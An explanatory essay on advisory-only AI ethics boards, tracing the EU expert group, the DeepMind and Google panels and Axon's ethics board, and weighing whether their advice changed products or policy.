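# What became of advisory-only AI ethics boards and councils

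## What an advisory-only ethics body is and how to judge its influence

An advisory-only AI ethics body is a board, council, committee or centre that recommends how an organisation should build, sell or use artificial intelligence, but cannot require, block or delay anything. Companies and governments set up many from about 2016, and a good number closed, changed their names or merged within a few years. How they ended is mostly public knowledge, but it is much harder to establish whether their advice ever changed a product.

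*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body "intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The definition covers boards with and without binding power, meaning authority, from law or a company's own rules, that the decision maker must obey. An advisory-only body has no such power. It sends recommendations, which the recipients may follow, ignore or never answer. Three other kinds of body do have binding power. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, can fine a company and order it to stop what it is doing. A research ethics board can block a study on human subjects. A company's board of directors sets its strategic priorities and can replace its senior executives.

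A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions enforceable, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the company can still break the contract and accept the liability. They think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of a board inside the company legally binding. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of whose decisions bound its company in practice was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Facebook and Instagram on what users may post.

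Advisory-only bodies come in four kinds, and the kind largely settles what the members get to see.

- An outside corporate council consists of academics and other non-employees who meet a few times a year. Google's short-lived council of 2019 is the best-known example.
- An internal corporate committee, such as Microsoft's Aether Committee, draws on the company's own staff. They hear of plans earlier and know whom to talk to, but management can disband the committee at will, and members who oppose a profitable product may suffer for it at work.
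- A government centre advises ministers on policy for a whole country, as the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did.
- A committee that serves a single public agency, such as a police force, looks at particular tools that the agency wants to use. Of the four, it usually sits closest to deployment decisions: decisions to release, sell, use, restrict, delay or withdraw a particular AI product or tool.

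### Why so many appeared between 2016 and 2019

By April 2019 it was hard to find a well-known technology firm without some ethics initiative, the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Lerman wrote in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. They attributed these initiatives to worries about racial and gender bias in facial recognition, job losses, and police and military uses of AI. Employees also applied pressure, and Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its staff protested. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to sit on Google's council, told the reporters that companies also worry about liability and want to be able to show that they tried to build a product properly before releasing it.

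Governments were doing much the same. In 2018 Denmark appointed an expert group on data ethics, the UK launched its centre, and the German parliament and government each set up a commission (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Ben Wagner, an AI researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) that panels appealed to officials because almost everyone in technology policy agreed that something must be done but hardly anyone could say what, which made ethics the "easy" or "soft" option. A government can appoint a panel in weeks, without passing a law.

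### Four routes by which powerless advice can work

The simplest route is private persuasion, in which an adviser talks to an executive and the executive reconsiders. Schuett and colleagues expect this to work better when the advisers can speak directly to the board of directors, when they are senior enough for executives to take them seriously, and when the directors already care about the risk. Such persuasion leaves little trace, so a committee that regularly talks its company out of bad ideas can look the same from outside as one that nobody listens to.

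Advisers can persuade an organisation more easily if they see its plans early. A recommendation made at the design stage may take engineers a week to carry out, whereas the same recommendation on the eve of a launch may require the company to abandon the product. But the organisation usually chooses what to show its advisers, and when.

A body that publishes its objections can influence a company through other people. Journalists can report the objections, employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can press the directors. Schuett and colleagues list all of these among the non-legal means of making a company listen. This influence depends heavily on the body's terms of reference, which set out what it may examine, whom it advises and what it may publish. A committee that needs its host's permission to publish loses most of this influence.

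Resignation is a last resort because each member can use it only once and loses all further access by doing so. Threatening to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning. A company that recruited respected outsiders for their reputation can be harmed when they leave, though less so if few people knew they were members.

### A test of influence and a scale of outcomes

None of these routes guarantees an effect, and a decision that matches the advice may have had quite different causes. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

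1. Was the advice specific, and did the decision maker have it before deciding? Nobody can check whether a company followed a recommendation to "consider fairness".
2. Was the decision maker heading the other way? A company that does what it had already planned to do has not followed anyone's advice.
3. Did the decision change?
4. Would another cause have been enough? Lawsuits, staff protests, bad press, budget cuts and technical failures often push in the same direction as an ethics board.

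The case for influence is strong if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. If the fourth answer is also yes, the advice may still have contributed, but it is hard to show that it was needed.

Suppose a hospital plans to launch a chatbot in June that tells patients whether they need to come in. Minutes from February show that managers approved a launch without nurses to save money. In March the hospital's ethics committee recommends, in writing, that a nurse check every answer that tells a patient to stay at home, and in May the managers add the check. The committee can plausibly claim credit, because its advice was specific and early and the managers reversed a decision they had already made. Now suppose that in April the hospital's insurer had refused to cover the chatbot without that check. Patients would get the same chatbot, but the committee's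 claim to credit would be weak, because the insurer's refusal would probably have been enough by itself.

What happened to the product is a separate matter from who caused it, and it needs its own scale.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The deployment goes ahead as planned | The chatbot launches in June without nurses |
| Changed conditions | It goes ahead with new limits or safeguards | It launches in June with the nurse check |
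| Delay | The decision maker moves the date back | It launches in November, after a trial |
| Cancellation | The decision maker drops the plan before release | The hospital gives up the chatbot |
| Later reversal | The deployment goes ahead and the decision maker then withdraws it | It launches in June and the hospital switches it off in September |

Later reversal comes last because it occurs after patients have used the chatbot for three months, not because it is the largest effect.

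The method misses advice that worked in private and left no document. It also misses deterrence, where managers never propose a tool because they expect the committee to object. Both omissions make advisory bodies look weaker than they are. The method can also make them look stronger, because an organisation that wants to look responsible has an incentive to credit its advisers with a decision it made for other reasons.

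### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics think the question of influence misses the point, because these bodies exist to avoid or replace regulation. Wagner credits the term for this, "ethics washing", to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge in May 2018. He argued that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an alternative to rules that governments were unable or unwilling to write. A year later, speaking to O'Brien and Lerman, he described companies "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". In slides for a European Parliament panel, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" in order to delay, avoid, deter or substitute for regulation.

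Both versions turn on motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. Wagner's essay also contains something easier to check, a list of six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously:

- it involves all the relevant outside parties early and regularly;
- it provides for independent external oversight;
- it explains openly why its members took their decisions;
- it keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify the choice;
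- it does not let ethics replace fundamental rights;
- it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

None of the six expressly demands a veto, so an advisory-only body could in principle pass.

People in the industry were similarly divided. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman that the initiatives were on the whole "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but conceded that the chief executive decides which suggestions to adopt and that it was too early to judge the results. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work, said that companies that want oversight with no authority to restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Both could be right about the same company, since executives may found a council for publicity and later drop a product on its advice, or found one in good faith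 and then ignore it. The four questions above therefore leave out motive.

### The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

Metzinger was speaking from experience. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed him to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. The group was advisory by design, since the Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) define such groups as "consultative bodies". It most resembled a government centre, though it had a fixed task and an end date. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the group. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, also counts lobbying associations as industry, which brings that side to 26 members, or half the group.

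"Red lines" were uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The agenda for the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) on 8 November lists a subgroup of that name under "Thomas & Urs", meaning Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held workshops and proposed several candidates, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. The AI HLEG had already softened the language by the public draft of 18 December, which discussed these subjects under the heading "critical concerns" and noted that members had not agreed on how far they were concerns at all. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

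Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, who also sat in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. In her statement on the day of publication, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. In an op-ed that week, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject.

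Pressure came from academics as well as industry. A section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop consciousness or escape human control, was reduced to a footnote after two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Their threat swayed fellow members rather than the Commission.

Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, answered the critics later in 2019. She wrote that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so anyone who objected to that should complain to the Commission. The group worked by consensus, which meant that no faction could impose its views, and every member had the right to publish a dissent. Nobody did, including Metzinger. But a consensus rule also lets a determined minority keep a phrase out, which weakens this defence. Her case is stronger on the text itself, which still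 tells developers that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form", although it leaves them to work out which systems this applies to.

Her best evidence is the group's second report, of June 2019, which urged the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory checks before use for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group founded, includes a summary that lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals first. A body whose only function was to stave off regulation would hardly have asked for such a ban. Access Now, a digital rights organisation in the group, welcomed the ban but objected that the report's overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as possible. Klöver and Fanta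 report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited the companies. Since the second report still appeared in June, the pause probably caused a delay of months at most.

The Commission moved more slowly than some of the group's members wanted. After it published a consultation document, the White Paper of February 2020, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had failed to listen to its own experts. The group's mandate ended that July. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* found many of the guidelines' requirements in the proposal, but listed privacy, explainability and non-discrimination among those not fully incorporated. The Act became law in 2024, and lawmakers restated the group's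 seven principles in the EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, while still calling them non-binding.

The Act covers only some of the red lines. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military uses, so autonomous weapons fall outside it.

The four questions can help judge how much of this was the group's doing, although the outcome scale does not apply because the group advised on legislation rather than a product. Its advice on scoring was specific and came almost two years before the proposal. The second question is the difficult one, because the Commission was plainly not set against having a law. Ursula von der Leyen, its incoming president, had promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, though only the White Paper arrived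 in that time. Political will at the top could have produced a law without any expert group. The claim that the group shaped the law's content is much better founded, since the lawmakers cited its guidelines by name.

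## Google and DeepMind's outside ethics panels

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Over the next five years the two companies promised or set up three outside ethics panels: a board for DeepMind as a whole, a review panel for its health business and a council for Google itself. None still exists. Only the health panel left a detailed public record, so nearly all the evidence on whether advice changed anything comes from that panel.

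### The board that Google promised in 2014

As part of its purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against misuse of DeepMind's technology. Neither company announced this, and the public learned of it through a leak to the technology news site The Information. Within days, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They could not tell whether it was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction.

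The companies never gave much of an answer. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign that they took ethics seriously, but they would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met.

Years later, journalists reported that the board had met in August 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk among those present. There is no public record of a second meeting. Journalists also reported an agreement under which the board would control any human-level AI that DeepMind built. If that is right, the board was more than advisory on paper, although it would have gained this power only once DeepMind had built such an AI.

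DeepMind's managers kept asking for more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Neither idea made financial sense to Google, because it had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

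The 2014 board fails on the first of the four questions, since nobody outside knows of any advice it gave. Secrecy also made it a weaker check on Google, because journalists and staff could not take up objections they never heard, and a member unknown to the public could not embarrass the company much by resigning.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel

DeepMind took a far more open approach in its health business, announcing an Independent Review Panel when it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016. The business's main product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS algorithm to read blood tests, not AI, although DeepMind hoped to add AI later. The company's research projects on eye scans, radiotherapy planning and breast screening did use machine learning.

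In October and November 2015 the Royal Free London, an NHS hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test the Streams app. New Scientist reported critically on the arrangement in April 2016, and other media followed.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the nine reviewers himself and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes unusually generous terms. Members took no pay, signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish a report each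 year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to run a secretariat and hire experts of their choosing, and it covered the excess when they spent £59,315.

Hetan Shah, then director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should follow suit.

The reviewers used the money to hire their own security testers and a law firm, Mills & Reeve. The testers found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, one of medium severity and the rest low. DeepMind let the firm's lawyers read the contracts without redactions. They concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", meaning it handled the records on the hospital's behalf, so legal responsibility for the transfer lay with the Royal Free. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, ruled against the Royal Free in the same week and took the same view of DeepMind's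 role.

The privacy campaigners at medConfidential complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers "seem happy with that". After a press briefing, Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data. The regulator's ruling supports the panel on the law. But the reviewers declined to comment further on the transfer because it was legally the hospital's problem, even though they had written that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google.

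#### Which recommendations DeepMind followed

DeepMind Health replied point by point to the review panel's first report in *Independent Reviewers* (2017). In its second report a year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) revisited the company's promises. No rule required the company to respond to the panel's advice, but it behaved as if one did. Outsiders can therefore compare the advice with the results, which is rarely possible with a corporate panel.

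| What the panel advised in July 2017 | What DeepMind Health had done by June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Publish all future contracts with public bodies | Published its contract with Yeovil hospital, having already published three others |
| Deal with the security weaknesses | Limited repeated login requests and planned further fixes, to the panel's satisfaction |
| Make Streams clearer and easier to use | Developed a warning for lost signal, improved the filters and replaced an ambiguous button |
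| Consult medical colleges and other professional bodies early | Met the colleges of physicians, surgeons and radiologists, among others |
| Draw up a strategy for engaging the public | Held patient events and built a group of more than 50 patients and carers, but had no cohesive plan for following up |
| Consider infection risks from phones on wards | Replied that this was a matter for hospitals, and passed the point on to them |
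| Consider the effects on litigation, staffing and the monitoring of staff performance | Replied that it had not designed Streams to manage performance or plan staffing, and that courts could have its logs |

Several of these changes look less impressive because DeepMind already seemed to be heading in that direction. It was publishing contracts before the panel asked it to make that a firm policy, and the reviewers had praised it for doing so.

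The alert button in Streams is a better example. When the app raised an alert, it asked the clinician "Will you see this person" and offered yes or no. Experts at Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy that the panel had hired, thought the answers could be ambiguous, and in 2017 the firm recommended that DeepMind develop the feature further. DeepMind replaced the two answers with three options, one of which kept the alert in the inbox until somebody dealt with it. The advice was specific and written, and the product changed afterwards. However, DeepMind might have made the change without the panel, because more than 100 doctors and nurses regularly tested the app and could have complained about the same thing. On the scale of outcomes, this counts as changed conditions, though the change was small and cost the company very little.

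The panel also won better terms for its members, including £6,157 a year and longer appointments. In return, the reviewers agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and to let DeepMind's head of applied AI have the final say on new members.

#### The warning about Alphabet

The panel's second report examined Alphabet's ownership of DeepMind Health. The company had made several promises that went beyond what the law required, and the panel asked what would happen to those promises if the company's managers left or Alphabet gave different orders: "could this all be ended?" It urged the company to entrench its separation from Alphabet, specify what data could ever pass between them, and find ways to make its voluntary commitments last.

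Dominic King, who led DeepMind Health, replied that June in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He promised to share the business's plans for making money once they were further along, and pointed out that its contracts bound it to use patient data only as hospitals instructed. That was true, but the reviewers had asked about promises that were not in the contracts. King did not mention separation from Alphabet.

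Five months later, on 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, whose size would help them take the app to hospitals around the world. They said patient data would stay under the hospitals' strict control. They did not mention the panel, but news soon emerged that it would close. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the company explained that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and the business was now becoming part of something global.

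There is some sense in this, because nine people with mostly British experience would have struggled to oversee a worldwide health business. But Streams was still running in British hospitals on British patients' data, and Google could have kept the panel for those hospitals or recruited members from elsewhere. Critics also cited Suleyman's 2016 assurance that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google "accounts, products or services". Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free deal, called Google's way of reconciling the move with that promise "sleight of hand".

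According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. So the takeover put in doubt even a recommendation that DeepMind had accepted without difficulty. The Royal Free London replaced its DeepMind agreements with ones from Google Health UK in September 2019, and Google dropped Streams in 2021.

The panel gave specific advice on the separation from Alphabet five months before the announcement, and the company did the opposite. The company may already have been planning the move in June without telling the reviewers. DeepMind had listened to the panel about buttons, patient events and security, but the panel could not protect itself when the owner reorganised the business.

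### Google's council of 2019

Google's own council grew out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract. After thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract, Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. The principles barred the company from using AI to develop weapons (The Japan Times, 2019).

On 26 March 2019 Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. It would consider hard cases under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker planned four meetings during 2019, starting in April, and a published report summarising the discussions. He did not give the council power to decide anything. Its eight members were:

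- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa;
- De Kai, a specialist in language and music technology at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology;
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull;
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath;
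- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington;
- Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who had also served on the EU's expert group;
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Acquisti was the first to withdraw, on Saturday 30 March, saying he did not believe the council was the "right forum" for the subject, according to The Logic's *Google's brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*. On Monday 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding that the company remove James.

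#### The dispute over Kay Coles James

The letter called James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported, and linked these views to the council's work. The passages in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* argued that the harms of AI follow historical patterns of discrimination, and that Google should put people from vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. Examples included police surveillance tools and software that fails to recognise trans people. The letter started with 580 signatures, some of them from academics and others outside the company. In the end, 2,476 Google employees signed it, and Common Dreams (2019) also counted more than 300 outside supporters.

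The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* that Gibbens had attracted a separate petition. Her appointment reopened the quarrel over military work that Project Maven had started and the AI Principles had been meant to settle.

The other members came under pressure to explain why they were staying. When asked whether she was comfortable serving with James, Bryson replied, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity organisation Project Include, later criticised Google for not telling the members who their colleagues would be.

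A week after the council ended, James (2019) defended her place on it in a Washington Post article, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She argued that Google had enormous control over what Americans read, and that conservatives suspected it of skewing search results against them. Inviting a conservative, she argued, suggested that Google meant to treat different views fairly. She rejected being called a bigot, recalling that white pupils had stuck her with pins when she helped to integrate a Virginia school in 1961. She wrote that her colleagues on the council would now not get the chance to question her about her views. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* added that she would have brought balance to a left-leaning industry.

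Parts of this are persuasive. A company whose products reach people of every political view has reason to hear from conservatives, and James had worked in government at local, state and federal level. One seat in eight on an advisory council would not have let her decide anything. But such a seat confers standing more than power, and the employees did not want Google to give her that standing. Google also could have included a conservative without choosing James. It could have looked for one with a background in technology or privacy law, whose record on trans people would not have alarmed its staff.

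The two sides also disagreed about what the council was for. Leaving out conservatives would have been a serious flaw if the council was meant to reflect the range of American political opinion, but if it was meant to protect the people AI was most likely to harm, it made little sense to appoint someone whom many of them regarded as an opponent. Google had not said which it wanted. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that the company had announced the members without explaining how it chose them. Patrick Lin, who had puzzled over the DeepMind board five years earlier, complained that the council had only one philosopher.

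#### The end of the council

Employees had asked Google to remove one member of the council, but Google cancelled the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note above Walker's original post, the company wrote that it had "become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it was "going back to the drawing board".

The council never met or gave any advice, so its collapse doesn't show whether Google would have followed its advice. The episode shows how quickly a body can lose its legitimacy when its host picks the members privately and gives no criteria. The employees made Google reverse a decision within three days, which no advisory council can do by itself. They had leverage because the company needed their work.

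Several of the experts quoted in MIT Technology Review thought the design would have failed even with different members. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a council with authority to refuse projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that engineers were constantly changing. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendation standing in the way of "what the market demands". Because Google cancelled the council, these predictions were never tested.

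Piper made a more modest suggestion in a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). A better board would meet more often and make specific recommendations publicly, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. DeepMind Health's reviewers worked in much the same way until the company closed their panel, less than five months before Google created ATEAC.

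### The AI Principles after 2019

After the cancellation, Google relied on the internal reviews it had already set up to apply its AI Principles. Google said in December 2018 that a team of specialists made the first assessment, senior experts advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. It said it had completed more than 100 reviews by then, and that one result was a decision not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

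Unlike ATEAC, those executives had the authority to stop a product. But they worked for the company that wanted to sell it, and outsiders saw few of their decisions. Evan Selinger, Lin's co-author in 2014, told MIT Technology Review that people in the field considered the principles flexible enough that Google wouldn't have to give up any long-term growth. He also thought the company had not properly defined what would happen if someone broke the principles.

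The 2018 version of Google's AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version without the list. It promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google explained the change in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, which had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of its sale to Google. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

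The revised wording still gives reviewers grounds to refuse weapons work, and it does not require Google to take any on. But outsiders can more easily enforce a flat ban through publicity, because they can see when a company breaks it. DeepMind Health's reviewers identified the same weakness in 2018, when they asked how a voluntary promise could survive if the owner changed its mind. By 2025 Google had no standing outside panel that could raise that question publicly.

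Google has not announced another council like ATEAC, but it consults outside specialists on particular subjects and lets some of them test its models before release. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained independent assessments from firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Such testers look for dangerous abilities and security flaws in a particular model, and their job does not include judging whether Google should sell AI to an army or a police force.

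## Axon's AI Ethics Board and the Taser drone

Axon, an Arizona company once called Taser International, makes the stun weapons that about 94% of American police agencies use and is the country's largest maker of police body cameras. In April 2018, it set up an outside board to advise it on AI and other police technology. This was a year before Google announced ATEAC, a council that never met. Axon's board lasted four years and published several reports, and the company accepted some of its advice and rejected some.

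### How the board worked

By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including New York University law professor Barry Friedman, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and former Seattle police chief Kathleen O'Toole. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman directed, to help pay for running meetings and drafting reports.

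The members' job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". In return, Axon made written promises, which it called operating principles. When it was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks, it would let the board discuss the pros and cons, and consult the board again before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. It also promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how it had tried to remove bias.

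The board could publish, but its members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, unlike DeepMind Health's reviewers. The agreements covered anything still in development. Members could comment freely on a product once Axon made it public, but had to keep it secret if Axon dropped it. Outsiders therefore cannot see the cases in which the board's advice would have worked best. The members wrote in 2019 that their deliberations seemed to have changed which products Axon developed, but they named none that it had given up.

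Axon also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join the board, but most declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that more than 40 civil rights and technology groups objected to Axon's direction on the day of the board's first meeting. Their open letter asked the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical regardless of safeguards, and to put people from heavily policed neighbourhoods at the centre of its work. The board conceded that it was less diverse than it should be. The surveillance litigation director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the letter, later served on the board.

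### Face recognition on body cameras

Axon was considering adding face recognition to its cameras when it founded the board, and the members spent most of their first year on the subject. They examined three relatively mild uses: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three were harder than they looked. For example, nobody could say how often drivers forgot their licences, so the benefit of identifying them was unknown.

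The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on body cameras. It performed poorly on moving cameras in bad light, and worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop "face matching" products, which compare a face with a database, for its cameras or its evidence software. It did not object to software that only detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage.

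The board had asked Axon to stop developing face matching products, but Axon agreed only not to sell them. In a statement printed in the magazine Complex, chief executive Rick Smith said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", citing ethical concerns and technical limitations.

The advice was specific and came before the announcement, so it passes the first of the four questions. The second question is harder to answer. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, although they were following the research closely. The members therefore helped rule out an option Axon was considering, a smaller achievement than stopping a project under way. They did get a new public promise. But Axon had other good reasons to hold back in 2019, including the opposition of those 40 groups and camera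 batteries too weak to scan faces through a whole shift. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, also kept proactive face recognition off its body cameras, citing its own ethical principles. The board probably made Axon's position firmer and more public, but Axon might well have sold no such camera that year anyway. On the scale of outcomes this was a delay, since both the board and Smith left open the possibility of adding face recognition later.

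### Number-plate readers and a social-media tool

The board had less effect on number-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and check their plates against police lists. In October 2019 Axon announced that its next dashboard camera, Fleet 3, would do this, and the board released its second report at the same time, according to Gizmodo's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition to Cops’ Dash Cams*. The board wrote the report in response to Axon's plan to enter the market. It called for regulation of the whole industry and made 15 recommendations, including that police should not use the readers without public review and that an alert alone should not justify stopping a car, as the privacy group EPIC's *Axon Ethics Board* (2019) noted with approval.

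Axon could not carry out some of this advice by itself, because it does not decide when an officer may stop a car. In early meetings, it had told the board that it could not dictate its customers' policies at all. The members disagreed, because a company can design a product so that some kinds of misuse are difficult and others leave a record. They reviewed Fleet 3 again in 2020. When nine of them later listed the board's achievements, they mentioned Axon's support for legislation on plate readers but not any change to the camera. The advice therefore seems to have affected Axon's lobbying more than its product.

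A less well-known case from 2020 is better evidence of influence. Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites after the board objected. The advice was about one particular product, and Axon had plainly intended to go ahead with it. The account comes from the resigning board members, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), which does not say how close the tool was to reaching customers or whether anyone else had objected. But the members had quarrelled with Axon by then and had little reason to flatter it.

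The same statement says Axon had rejected the board's advice "on some prior occasions" but gives no examples. The members had also warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. They had accepted being overruled before, so it is more significant that most of them left in 2022.

### A year of work on a police drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. A subcommittee did research and questioned Axon's staff, and the full board discussed the idea for over a year.

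The members considered only the use they found most persuasive, which was stopping an armed person beyond the range of a handheld Taser. A handheld Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers further away often use a gun. A drone could carry the Taser closer and might save the person's life. Some members ruled out other uses from the start, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border.

They then designed a pilot with the strongest safeguards they could think of, and agreed to vote on it as if Axon would adopt every one. The safeguards included:

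- a human decision for every shot, with no standing orders to fire at, say, anyone holding a gun;
- a lock that kept the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the law and police policy;
- approval by elected lawmakers before a police force could use the drone;
- an officer at the scene, able to see both the drone and the suspect unless that was unsafe;
- public information on each use, including video;
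- a way for Axon to disable the drones of a force that misused them.

Members also wanted to know whether Tasers replace guns, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies provided evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not fire their guns less often, although force declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. A British study found that police used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-carrying officers, but more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for Tasers. In Las Vegas, officers chose the Taser over more serious force, but in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. These findings offer little support for the claim that an armed drone would save lives, but they do not refute it, because all three studies concerned handheld Tasers, whose short range was the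 problem ION was supposed to solve.

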